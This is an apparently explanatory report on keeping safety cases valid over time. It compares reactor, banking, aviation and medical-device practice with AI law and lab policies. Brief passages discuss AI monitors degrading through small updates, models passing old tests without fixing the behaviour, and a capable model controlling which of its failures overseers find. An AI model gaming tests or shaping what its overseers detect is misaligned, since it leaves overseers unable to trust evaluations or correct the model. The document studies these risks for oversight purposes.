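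The NRC has been slow to respond. In 2007, an outside expert assessed the basis for a new version of the guide (Was, *Review of Technical Basis for Revision of Regulatory Guide 1.99*, 2007), but Revision 2 stayed in use. In March 2022, the staff asked the NRC's commissioners for permission to change the rules, and the commissioners acted on the request on 15 July 2025 (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2025). They endorsed more surveillance testing and a corrected curve for high-dose materials. In June 2026, the NRC still had no schedule for the new rule, according to Poehler's *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* (2026). The staff had just released a white paper on the options, and *RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term Operation* (NRC, 2026) announced a public meeting for 17 November.

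The electricity industry's research institute has put irradiated samples back into two reactors to raise their dose. It expects 27 new high-dose data points, but only after 2028.

Some of this delay is defensible, since the estimated risk was low and many plants will never reach the doses in question. But although the 1988 guide set a test for whether one plant's data were credible, it set none for when the accumulated data would require a new curve. The NRC therefore had to argue that question from the beginning once the evidence arrived.

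### Counting a bank's bad days

A bank can test its risk model much faster because the model makes a new prediction every trading day. The model calculates value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 percent of days. Each day with a larger loss is an exception. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, a sound model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, specified in advance how regulators should respond to the number of exceptions. Up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where the bank normally has to hold extra capital, and the amount rises with each exception. Ten or more put it in a red zone, where regulators presume that the model is faulty.

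If the days are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k exceptions:

P(k) = C(250, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where p is the true chance of an exception on any day, and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the chances for each zone gives:

| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
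| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model leaves the green zone about one year in nine and has a 68 percent chance of leaving it at least once in ten separate years. A model with 98 percent coverage has exceptions twice as often as the bank claims, yet stays green in 44 percent of years. A yellow result is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsound, while a red result is very strong evidence, which justifies treating them differently.

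More data would separate the models better. With 1,000 days of data and a cut-off of 15 or more exceptions, the test would flag the sound model about 8 percent of the time and miss the 98 percent model about 10 percent of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, by which time the bank has probably changed both its model and its investments. Exceptions also tend to cluster in market crises, so the true error rates differ from those in the table. Five exceptions in one week should worry a regulator more than five spread over a year.

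The current Basel standard, which formally took effect in January 2023, keeps the 250 days, the 99 percent level and the same boundaries, but calls the middle zone amber. The original rules multiplied a bank's measured risk by 3 in the green zone and 4 in the red. The new rules multiply by 1.5 and 2, because they use a different and generally larger measure of risk. They also test each trading desk separately. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 percent level, or more than 30 at 97.5 percent, the bank can't use its own model to set capital for that desk. National regulators adopt these rules on their own timetables, and the European Union and Britain have both postponed parts of them.

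### Testing without waiting for the end of the year

An analyst who waits a year to count exceptions may leave a badly broken model in use for months. Repeating the same test every day raises the chance of a false alarm, because each check is another opportunity for one. A sequential test avoids this problem because its error rates account for continuous checking.

The best-known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The analyst keeps a running score:

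S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t)

The weight w_t is positive when the day's result suggests a faulty model and negative when it suggests a sound one. The score can't fall below zero, so a long good record can't hide a later failure. The analyst raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold h.

The standard weights for detecting a rise in exceptions from 1 percent of days to 2 percent are ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.69, for a day with an exception and ln(0.98/0.99), or −0.01, for a day without one. About 68 days without an exception therefore offset one exception. With the alarm threshold h set at 2.5, four exceptions within about a month would trigger the alarm, but four spread evenly over a year would not.

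On average, this CUSUM test gives one false alarm in about 15 years and detects the 98 percent model in a little under two years. Counting exceptions once a year and acting on five or more takes about as long to detect that model, but gives a false alarm every nine years. The CUSUM's advantage is larger for a model with only 95 percent coverage, which it detects after about 100 trading days on average. A lower threshold would speed up detection but make false alarms more frequent, so the threshold should depend on how much harm a false alarm does. These figures again assume that exceptions are independent from day to day.

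### Claims about events that rarely happen

No sequential test can make incidents happen sooner. Suppose a safety case claims that a system will cause at most one serious incident per 100 years of operation, but the true rate is one per 10 years. There is a 37 percent chance of no serious incident in the first 10 years and a 5 percent chance of none in the first 30, and until one occurs, the clean record looks like support for the claim.

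A single incident can contradict the claim, though. The claim allows at most a 3 percent chance of an incident within three years, so if the system causes one in that time, the operator should reopen the safety case without waiting for a second. Watching for incidents is little help in checking stricter claims. If the real chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000 per year, a thousand times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, there would still be a 99.9 percent chance of operating for ten years without one.

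Operators watch for events that are more common than the harm and come before it. Suppose the safety case for a driverless car predicts one near miss per 10,000 trips and one crash per 1,000 near misses. After a million trips, the company should have recorded about 100 near misses and probably no crash. If it has recorded 300 near misses, the prediction has failed, and the company can find this out before anyone is hurt.

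The near misses can test only the first of those two numbers. The claim that one in 1,000 becomes a crash is still an extrapolation, and that fraction may change when the cars move to faster roads. The count also depends on what people report, so a company that punishes drivers for near misses will soon record fewer of them.

People can also start treating near misses as normal because nothing worse has followed, as they did with the Nimrod's fuel leaks. A threshold set in advance makes this harder, since anyone who wants to ignore it has to explain in writing why it no longer applies.

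#### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, builds such thresholds into the safety case through safety performance indicators, each of which ties a measurement and a limit to a specific claim. For example, a safety case might claim that the car's sensors miss a pedestrian at close range no more than once in a million encounters. The developer measures the miss rate on the road, and if it exceeds that limit, the claim is false, even if no car has hit anyone.

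A performance measure such as miles driven per crash can look good on average while an important assumption fails. An indicator that tracks that assumption shows which part of the argument no longer holds. Indicators can also cover things outside the vehicle, such as how often it meets an object its designers never listed, or how long a remote operator takes to answer a call for help.

An AI developer could also check its safety case against data collected after approval. If the case relies on a monitor that catches 95 percent of harmful requests, staff could regularly send known harmful requests through the live system and measure the share it catches. If the case relies on people approving the model's actions, the developer could plant a few actions that should be refused and count how many are approved. Both checks produce results every week, even if the catastrophe they are meant to prevent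 never occurs.

### Safety cases that update with the evidence

People will struggle to track by hand which claims still hold when there are dozens of indicators and the model changes every few weeks. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes tracking them with software called a Dynamic Safety Case Management System. The system combines the safety performance indicators of UL 4600 with a method from the driverless-car industry called checkable safety arguments. The developer writes the argument in a form that a computer can check for consistency and links each claim to the evidence and indicators that support it.

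When a test result changes or an indicator crosses its limit, the software traces the links upward and marks every claim that depends on it. If a new evaluation showed that a model could complete a type of cyberattack it used to fail at, the software would mark the claim that the model lacks this ability, and then the broader claim that it is safe to release. People would still decide whether to add safeguards, rewrite the argument or withdraw the model.

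Cârlan and colleagues tried the approach on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, not on the safety case of a model in use. They did not address whether the original argument is correct. The software can report that evidence no longer supports a claim, but it can't find a hazard the argument omits.

Later work describes obstacles that better software would not remove. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many companies build products on a model that another firm maintains. That firm may change the model without telling them, so a company's safety case can describe a system that no longer exists. A company could partly protect itself by running a fixed set of tests every day and re-checking its safety case whenever the results change without explanation, but it would miss changes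 that the tests don't cover.

People discover some of a model's abilities only after release, so no claim in the safety case mentions them and no indicator measures them. Lee and colleagues also note that many AI evaluations have no settled right answer, so developers compare a model with an existing system or rely on expert opinion. An indicator based on such a comparison can move because the baseline or the experts changed, even if the model's behaviour did not.

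Lee and colleagues propose linking safety cases to live measurements and keeping approved versions in a shared registry, where auditors could trace what changed. They still count dynamic safety-case management among "emerging ideas". It is an open question whether it would catch real problems earlier than a competent team using a spreadsheet.

### Re-scoring old models with newer tests

A low rate of observed misbehaviour can mean that a model behaves well or that the tests miss much of its misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 5 percent of tasks and the tests catch half of the cases, the developer observes a rate of 2.5 percent. The observed rate is the same if a later model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks and the tests catch a quarter of the cases. An indicator based on the observed rate would not show that misbehaviour had doubled.

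To separate these explanations, the developer can run its newest tests on an old model. The old model has not changed, so any difference in the score must come from the tests, apart from chance. These invented results show how much this can matter:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 10% |
| New model | not run | 6% |

The old model scored 4 percent for misbehaviour on the test used at its release, and the new model scored 6 percent on a newer test. The old model scores 10 percent when re-tested on the newer test, so misbehaviour fell from 10 to 6 percent even though the release scores show a rise. If everything the newer test flagged was real, the old test detected at most 40 percent of the old model's misbehaviour. The safety case approved on the basis of the 4 percent figure was too optimistic, and anyone still using the old model needs to know that.

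In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a mathematical model of whether oversight will keep up as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. The model predicts that newer tests will find more misbehaviour in the same AI system. EleutherAI reports finding support for this in Anthropic's model cards, which the company publishes with test results for each release.

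These results are useful evidence that earlier tests missed things, but weak evidence for EleutherAI's broader model. Almost any theory in which tests improve would lead to the same prediction. A newer test may also flag more because it defines misbehaviour more broadly, puts the AI in stranger situations or raises more false alarms. The results come from a single company, which designed the tests and chose which old AI models to run them on. EleutherAI found support for only one of its model's several predictions, and it admits that some of the most important inputs are based on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments.

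EleutherAI's use of repeated re-scoring is more promising. If developers keep inventing tests that find new problems in new models, but those tests find few more in the old models, the count of problems in the old models is probably close to complete. The developer could then estimate how much its original tests missed, though only some years after running them. EleutherAI warns that the count could settle too slowly to help with decisions, and that a sufficiently capable model might control which of its failures people find.

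Developers can also run old tests on new models. If a new model does much better on an old test than on a fresh one of the same kind, its training may have taught it to pass the old test without fixing the behaviour it measures. EleutherAI recommends that developers keep their old tests and the settings in which they used old models. Developers need the settings as well as a saved copy of the model, because the same model may behave differently with other tools or instructions.

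A safety case could include a prediction of how the model will score when the developer re-tests it with newer tests. At approval, the developer might report that it observed misbehaviour in 2 percent of tasks and predict that tests written over the next year will find no more than 4 percent in the same model. If they find 8 percent, the developer has to reopen the safety case. It should also increase the allowance for missed misbehaviour in the safety cases of newer models that passed the original tests.

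## Approvals with expiry dates, periodic reviews and change triggers

Comparing predictions with new data protects people only if someone notices when the two disagree. Regulators can also end or reopen an approval when nobody has noticed a problem. They can order a full review at fixed intervals, require a new assessment whenever someone changes the system, or set an expiry point after which the operator must stop unless it has new evidence.

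### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had made 89,680 flights was flying from Hilo to Honolulu at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage tore off. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the plane, killing her, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed on Maui.

*Boeing 737-200*, an account of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the failure to a joint where two panels of the fuselage skin overlapped. On early 737s, Boeing both glued and riveted these joints, intending the glue to carry the load. Where the glue failed, the rivets took the load instead, and small cracks grew from many rivet holes at once. These cracks are hard to find and can suddenly join into a long one. Engineers call the condition widespread fatigue damage once the cracks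 have weakened the structure below its required strength.

On the Aloha aircraft, the cracked fuselage skin did not flap open safely. Engineers had assumed that a growing crack would stop at the next reinforcing strap and open a flap of skin, which would release the cabin pressure safely. Several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to support this, so the special inspection programme for older aircraft left out the fuselage skin.

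Aloha had also measured its inspection interval in the wrong unit, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, explained in a letter to the airline (NTSB, 1989). A fuselage fatigues mainly from being pressurised, which happens once per flight, however short the flight is. Aloha completed a heavy inspection every 15,000 flight hours, more often than the 20,000 hours Boeing recommended. But Boeing had assumed about one and a half flights per hour, and Aloha's short hops between islands came to about three. Aloha's interval therefore allowed about 45,000 flights between inspections, compared with about 30,000 for Boeing's. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reviewing a model every six months when the risk depends on how many people use it or how much further training it has had.

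The NTSB mainly blamed the airline's maintenance. Boeing had recommended inspecting all joints of this kind, but the FAA had made the inspection compulsory for only one pair, which did not include the joint that failed. At the time of the inspection, five months before the accident, one of the joints that Aloha had to inspect had five cracks between 0.09 and 0.13 inches long. The equipment could reliably find cracks longer than 0.08 inches, so the NTSB concluded that the inspectors either did the inspection badly or did not do it. A passenger also saw a crack in the fuselage as she boarded the final flight, but she did not tell anyone.

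### The limit of validity

After the accident, the NTSB recommended testing the structure of every jet airliner to at least twice its planned service life. The FAA spent the next two decades dealing with widespread fatigue damage as it turned up. According to the FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), the agency issued about 100 safety orders on the problem, a quarter of them too urgent for the usual public comment. Mechanics often found the cracks by chance, for example while preparing an aircraft for painting. The FAA decided it could not rely on inspections and adopted a rule that limits how long an airliner may stay in service.

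The main provision is section 26.21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). It requires the company that holds the approval for a design, usually the manufacturer, to establish a "limit of validity" in flights, flight hours or both. The company must show that widespread fatigue damage will not occur before that limit. Related rules forbid airlines to fly an aircraft beyond it. If the manufacturer has not supplied a limit by the deadline, the airline must use a default figure, which for older 737s is 75,000 flights. The Aloha aircraft had flown almost 15,000 more than that. But the FAA published the figure 22 years after the accident, and a limit set in the 1980s might not have grounded the aircraft.

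The FAA had first proposed the name "initial operational limit". Boeing and other companies objected because the limit describes how much engineers know about the structure. Boeing defined the limit as the point where the engineering basis for the required maintenance no longer reliably predicts how the structure will behave, which in a safety case is the end of a validated range.

FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) explains how to set the limit:

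1. The manufacturer chooses a candidate limit.
2. It identifies the parts of the structure where many cracks could form together.
3. For each part, it estimates when half the fleet would have widespread fatigue damage if nobody intervened. The estimate needs full-scale fatigue tests and analysis, and should use evidence from aircraft in service if there is any.
4. It works out which inspections and replacements each part needs before the candidate limit, then keeps, raises or lowers the limit.

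The manufacturer can calculate when an airline must replace or modify a part by dividing the estimate from step 3 by 2 if inspections can find the cracks, or by 3 if they can't. Suppose half the fleet would have damage in a certain joint after 180,000 flights. If inspections work, the airline must replace the joint by 90,000 flights and might start inspecting it at 60,000. If they don't work, it must replace the joint by 60,000. With a limit of 75,000 flights, the airline would have to replace the joint only if inspections don't work. The manufacturer could lower the limit to 55,000 to avoid the replacement, or set it at 100,000 and require the replacement whether or not inspections work. The FAA accepts that no single limit is correct and that cost may affect the choice.

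Airlines may start flying a new type of aircraft before its fatigue test has finished, but until the test ends, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated. If the test has reached 40,000 flights, the limit is 20,000, and the manufacturer can raise it as the test continues. The test airframe has therefore simulated more flights than any aircraft in service has made, so it can reveal fatigue problems before they appear in the fleet, much as surveillance capsules show a reactor vessel's future condition.

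AI developers could adapt this rule. If a developer has run test copies of an agent for up to 200 hours at a time without serious trouble, it could let customers run the agent for up to 100 hours, and raise that limit as the tests get longer. The analogy is imperfect because each flight stresses a fuselage in a similar way, while an agent's hundredth hour may involve a task that the test never included. But the rule would keep customers from being the first to try very long runs.

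#### Extending the limit

Anyone, including an airline, may apply to extend a limit of validity. The applicant must show, with at least test evidence and analysis, that widespread fatigue damage will not occur before the new limit. The FAA treats an extension as a major change to the design and suggests allowing perhaps four years for further full-scale tests. An applicant can seek an extension for only some of the aircraft the old limit covers. Airlines that use the extension must carry out any additional inspections or replacements it depends on. If the evidence is not ready in time, the aircraft stop flying when they reach the old limit.

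Several airlines opposed the rule. American Airlines and others pointed out that widespread fatigue damage had not directly caused a catastrophic airliner accident since Aloha. Other critics wanted better maintenance instead of a limit, partly because two aircraft of the same model can have very different lives. Lynden Air Cargo warned that owners would take less care of an aircraft with only 1,000 flight hours left. The FAA answered that airlines had always retired old aircraft and had generally maintained them safely until retirement.

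The FAA expected the rule to force only one aircraft into retirement over 20 years, at a present-value cost of $3.6 million. It estimated the benefits at $4.8 million, all from fewer emergency orders and none from preventing accidents. The cost was low partly because some manufacturers planned to set their limits 33 to 180 percent above their original design goals. Limits that high will ground few aircraft, but they are still useful because the manufacturer has to produce evidence for the additional years.

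### Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants

A limit of validity covers one known form of damage. Nuclear regulators in many countries also require operators to re-examine the whole plant about every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), known as SSG-25, sets out 14 subjects for the review:

- **The plant:** its design, the actual condition of its equipment, proof that the equipment would work in an accident, and ageing.
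- **Safety analysis:** calculations of how particular accidents would unfold, estimates of how likely they are, and hazards such as fires, floods and earthquakes.
- **Experience:** the plant's own safety record, together with lessons from other plants and from research.
- **Management:** the organisation and its safety culture, procedures, human factors and emergency planning.
- **The environment:** the plant's radiological impact on its surroundings.

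The operator carries out the review and compares the plant with current standards and knowledge, even if it met every standard when it opened. Since then, someone may have discovered a fault line nearby, or an accident elsewhere may have revealed an unexpected way for pumps to fail. The operator then considers all the findings together, because weaknesses that look minor on their own may be serious in combination. It proposes improvements and a timetable, and explains why any remaining shortfalls are acceptable.

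Every nuclear site licence in Britain requires the operator to review and reassess its safety cases periodically. ONR, the nuclear regulator, examines the result. The licence has no expiry date, so a late or weak review does not automatically stop the reactor. ONR has to decide whether to demand more work, take enforcement action or order a shutdown. An airline, by contrast, has to ground its aircraft if it lacks evidence for an extension.

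The United States does not require these reviews. The NRC relies on continuous inspection, individual rule changes and an assessment of ageing when an operator applies to renew its licence. The 1988 embrittlement curve is a reason to doubt that this is enough. Three ten-yearly reviews would have fallen due by 2018, and at each one operators would have had to record whether they thought the curve still matched the evidence, even if they got the answer wrong.

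The main criticism of the ten-year interval is that it suits only slow change. Steel and concrete age over decades, and standards take years to revise, but cracks at Hunterston B appeared so fast that ONR approved running periods as short as four months. SSG-25 treats the ten-yearly review as an addition to routine reviews and to special reviews after important events. Ten years would be far too long for frontier AI. The review alone can take up to three years, and a capability that doubles every four months would double nine times in that period. A shorter interval would help, but a developer that had to examine 14 subjects every few months might soon start copying its answers from the previous review.

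### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators can also require a review when the system changes. This works only if someone recognises that the change matters, which did not happen with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In the original design, MCAS activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors detected both a steep angle to the airflow and strong acceleration. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

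Flight tests then showed a handling problem at low speeds too. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to cover it and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit. Boeing also removed strong acceleration as a condition for activation, so a false reading from one angle sensor could now activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches and the false reading continued, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

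Boeing kept its earlier assumption that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, correct it with the normal controls and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure to switch off the electric trim. The analysis allowed them about four seconds to react. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence against the assumption years before it made MCAS more powerful.

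The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. The test therefore left out the other warnings that a false angle reading sets off, including a loudly shaking control column and messages that the speed and altitude readings disagree. These warnings made it harder for the crews in both accidents to work out what was wrong with MCAS.

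Information about the change also failed to reach the people who needed it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA describing the new version in detail. FAA flight-test staff knew about the new version, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. A panel of ten aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function in the documents Boeing submitted. Boeing had spread the relevant facts among separate documents and separate groups at the FAA.

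After the second crash, the FAA explained that the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which engineers took to be high-speed cruise. That criterion was wrong for MCAS. The claim that a malfunction was manageable relied on how far the stabiliser could move, which signals could move it and when the pilots would have to respond, and the change altered all three. A better trigger would have listed the values that the claim relied on, including the 0.6 degrees, and required a new assessment if any of them changed.

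### Agreeing on changes before making them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to medical devices in advance. Manufacturers of devices that use AI often want to retrain the software after authorisation, and would otherwise need a new application for each significant change. Since December 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

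Under 2024 FDA guidance, a manufacturer's plan should describe the specific changes it intends to make. The plan should also explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release the new version, including the results that version must achieve. It should assess the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

For example, a company might sell software that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. The plan could allow retraining on images from new hospitals, provided that the new version finds at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs in a protected test set, both overall and in every major patient group. If a retrained version finds only 91 percent, the company must keep the old one in use. It can't lower the pass mark after seeing the result, because a change to the plan normally needs a new FDA review.

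The company would also need a new application to make the software look for tumours, or to offer it directly to patients instead of doctors, because either would change what the device is for. It would need one for any other significant change outside the plan too, even if its own tests go well. A company that makes such a change without authorisation is selling the device illegally.

A plan like this would have helped with MCAS. If Boeing and the FAA had agreed in advance on a maximum movement of 0.6 degrees and two independent signals, the 2016 version would clearly have been outside the agreement. Boeing's engineers would not have had to decide late in the project whether the change was important enough to reassess.

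Plans of this kind also rely on extrapolation, because the FDA judges a test today and trusts it to detect faults in software that doesn't yet exist. Reusing one test set for every update also makes it less independent, as with any held-out data. Frontier AI developers, moreover, often can't describe what an update will do. Retraining an X-ray program is meant to improve one known task, whereas a larger language model may gain abilities that nobody listed. A developer could still agree in advance on routine changes, such as updates to a content filter, and require a new safety case for a new base model.

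### Cost, speed and blind spots

| | Expiry point | Scheduled review | Change trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Whoever wants to continue past the limit | The operator, at each interval | Whoever wants to make the change |
| Main cost | New tests, or loss of a system that may still be safe | A large review even if little has changed | An assessment for each significant change |
| Speed | Stops use at the limit but not before | May leave a problem for years | Can act before the change takes effect |
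| If evidence is missing | Use stops | Use usually continues until the regulator intervenes | The change should wait, if someone recognises that it needs assessment |
| What it can miss | Damage that comes early or has another cause | Fast change between reviews | Wear, new knowledge and changes that someone wrongly calls minor |

Expiry dates give developers the strongest reason to collect evidence, because they lose the use of the system without it. An expiry date is hard to enforce when people depend on the system, since a regulator may extend it to avoid cutting off a hospital or a power supply. Frontier AI needs change triggers most urgently, because developers alter models and the software around them every few weeks. But a new jailbreak found by an outsider would not set off a trigger tied to the developer's own changes, so the approval would also need an expiry date.

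### Changes too small to trigger a review

Small changes can add up to a large one without any of them needing approval. Suppose a regulator approves an AI monitor that catches 95 percent of harmful requests, and requires a new review if an update lowers this rate by more than one percentage point. The developer then makes ten updates that each lower the rate by 0.6 points. No update triggers a review, but the monitor now catches only 89 percent of harmful requests, and the share it misses has more than doubled, from 5 to 11 percent.

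The developer might not notice the individual losses, because if it tests each version on 1,000 harmful requests, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.7 points. The six-point fall would be obvious only if someone compared the latest version with the one the regulator approved. With that comparison, the developer would expect to cross the one-point threshold at the second update. In its guidance on ordinary device changes, the FDA likewise tells manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version it most recently cleared, and to consider the combined effect of all changes since then.

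The FAA faced a similar problem when it wrote the limit-of-validity rule. The first proposal would have required companies to check repairs and alterations for widespread fatigue damage, but the final rule dropped this requirement for most of them. Several airlines supported the decision because other rules already covered repairs. According to the FAA, Boeing, Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency objected that some alterations could affect the limit itself. For example, an alteration that allowed higher cabin pressure would increase the load on the whole fuselage. Lynden Air Cargo supported dropping the checks, but said it did not understand how a manufacturer could validate its maintenance programme without validating the repairs it had approved.

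Comparing test scores with those of the approved version won't detect every combination of changes. A developer might give a model longer memory in March, access to e-mail in May and permission to act without approval in July. The model's scores could stay the same throughout, even though the changes together would let it carry out a plan over several weeks with nobody watching. MCAS became dangerous through a similar combination of larger stabilizer movements, reliance on one sensor and repeated activation. The MAX was approved as an amendment to a design that the FAA had first approved in 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft.

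Dividing the work among many people makes such combinations harder to see. Aloha had split its heavy inspection into 52 separate packages, and staff carried out many of them overnight before the aircraft flew again. The NTSB found that this had prevented a full assessment of the aircraft's condition. An AI developer could have the same difficulty if one team reviews model updates, another reviews tools and a third reviews safeguards. The developer could assign one person to list every change since the last approval, and require a review of the whole system after a fixed number of changes, however small.

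## Re-checking duties in AI law and company policy

The AI laws now in force rely on scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by changes. They have no equivalent of an airliner's limit of validity, the point at which use stops unless someone produces new evidence. They also mostly leave the developer to decide whether a change is large enough to need a re-check.

### Duties in law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks" (large-scale risks to society) and report serious incidents. The Act sets no interval for repeating the assessment, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) does. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show it another way.

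A signatory writes a Model Report for each covered model, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and gives it to the European Commission's AI Office. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets these duties, gives three examples: further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations that increase the risk, and a serious incident.

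The Code's own list is longer and includes access to additional tools, as well as developments that undermine the validity of earlier evaluations. The second matters most for a fitted model, because it can reopen a safety judgement even when the AI system hasn't changed. If the developer changes the AI model on purpose, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

The Code also sets a six-monthly deadline for a company's most capable models. OpenAI describes this as a duty to decide every six months whether to update the report. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

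- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code's rules for comparing models.

Comparing the model with the last update is sensible because it can catch small changes that add up. The other exceptions are harder to defend. Releasing a better model doesn't make the old one safer, and customers may keep using the old one for years. A comparison with another model also carries over any mistake made in judging that model, such as a test that missed half of its misbehaviour.

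The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, but a model is not automatically taken off the market when a report is late.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model or "substantially modified" version of an old one, but developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. They also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule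 they choose.

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to write vague promises, since it is easier to prove that a company missed a deadline than that it failed to act "as appropriate".

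New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. But it requires incident reports within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days, and has higher fines for repeat violations.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What the developer re-checks | When | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code | In force for companies that sign | Whether a model's risks are still acceptable | After a material change or serious incident, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Fine, restriction or recall |
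| California's SB 53 | In force | The company's framework | Every year | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risks of a new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | The same |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
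| OpenAI's training guidelines | Voluntary | The safety case for a training run | Before the run starts or continues, and when a new problem may invalidate the case | A leader's veto or a pause |

### Company triggers

OpenAI (2026) introduced its governance framework to explain how it meets the new laws. Its own rules, some of which go further, are still based on its older Preparedness Framework. The main trigger in those rules is a model's capability level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to create new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for those at the Critical level.

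The 2025 version of the framework also covers models already in use. OpenAI must re-check a model if a significant change in how it deploys the model means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. This is the right test for a safety case because it asks whether the old evidence fits the new situation. But the framework doesn't specify a number of users or a list of tools that would settle this, so careful reviewers could disagree.

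The capability levels are imprecise too. In the governance framework, a model reaches the middle tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI fixes in advance the test scores that may indicate a new level, then makes a "holistic judgment" using all the evidence. It makes some allowance for weak tests by treating the ability shown in a single round of testing as a minimum. It has also sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

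Anthropic's policy used to set more exact triggers, with fixed limits on compute growth and on the time between tests. The February 2026 version relies more on public risk reports, due every three to six months. Outsiders can easily check whether a report is late, but they will find it harder to judge whether the company should have reopened an assessment between reports.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its early-warning tests. Its policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, says that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review and approve the response plan once a model reaches a threshold, and names three internal councils as examples. The 2025 version also calls for a review of the safety case before DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical level.

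All three companies at least accept that testing before release is not enough. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that their policies typically called for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

### How the written frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much such policies commit a company to. In December 2025 they assessed the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0 to 100 percent. A framework scores 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 for partial coverage with little detail, and 75 for good coverage with minor gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all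 the scores.

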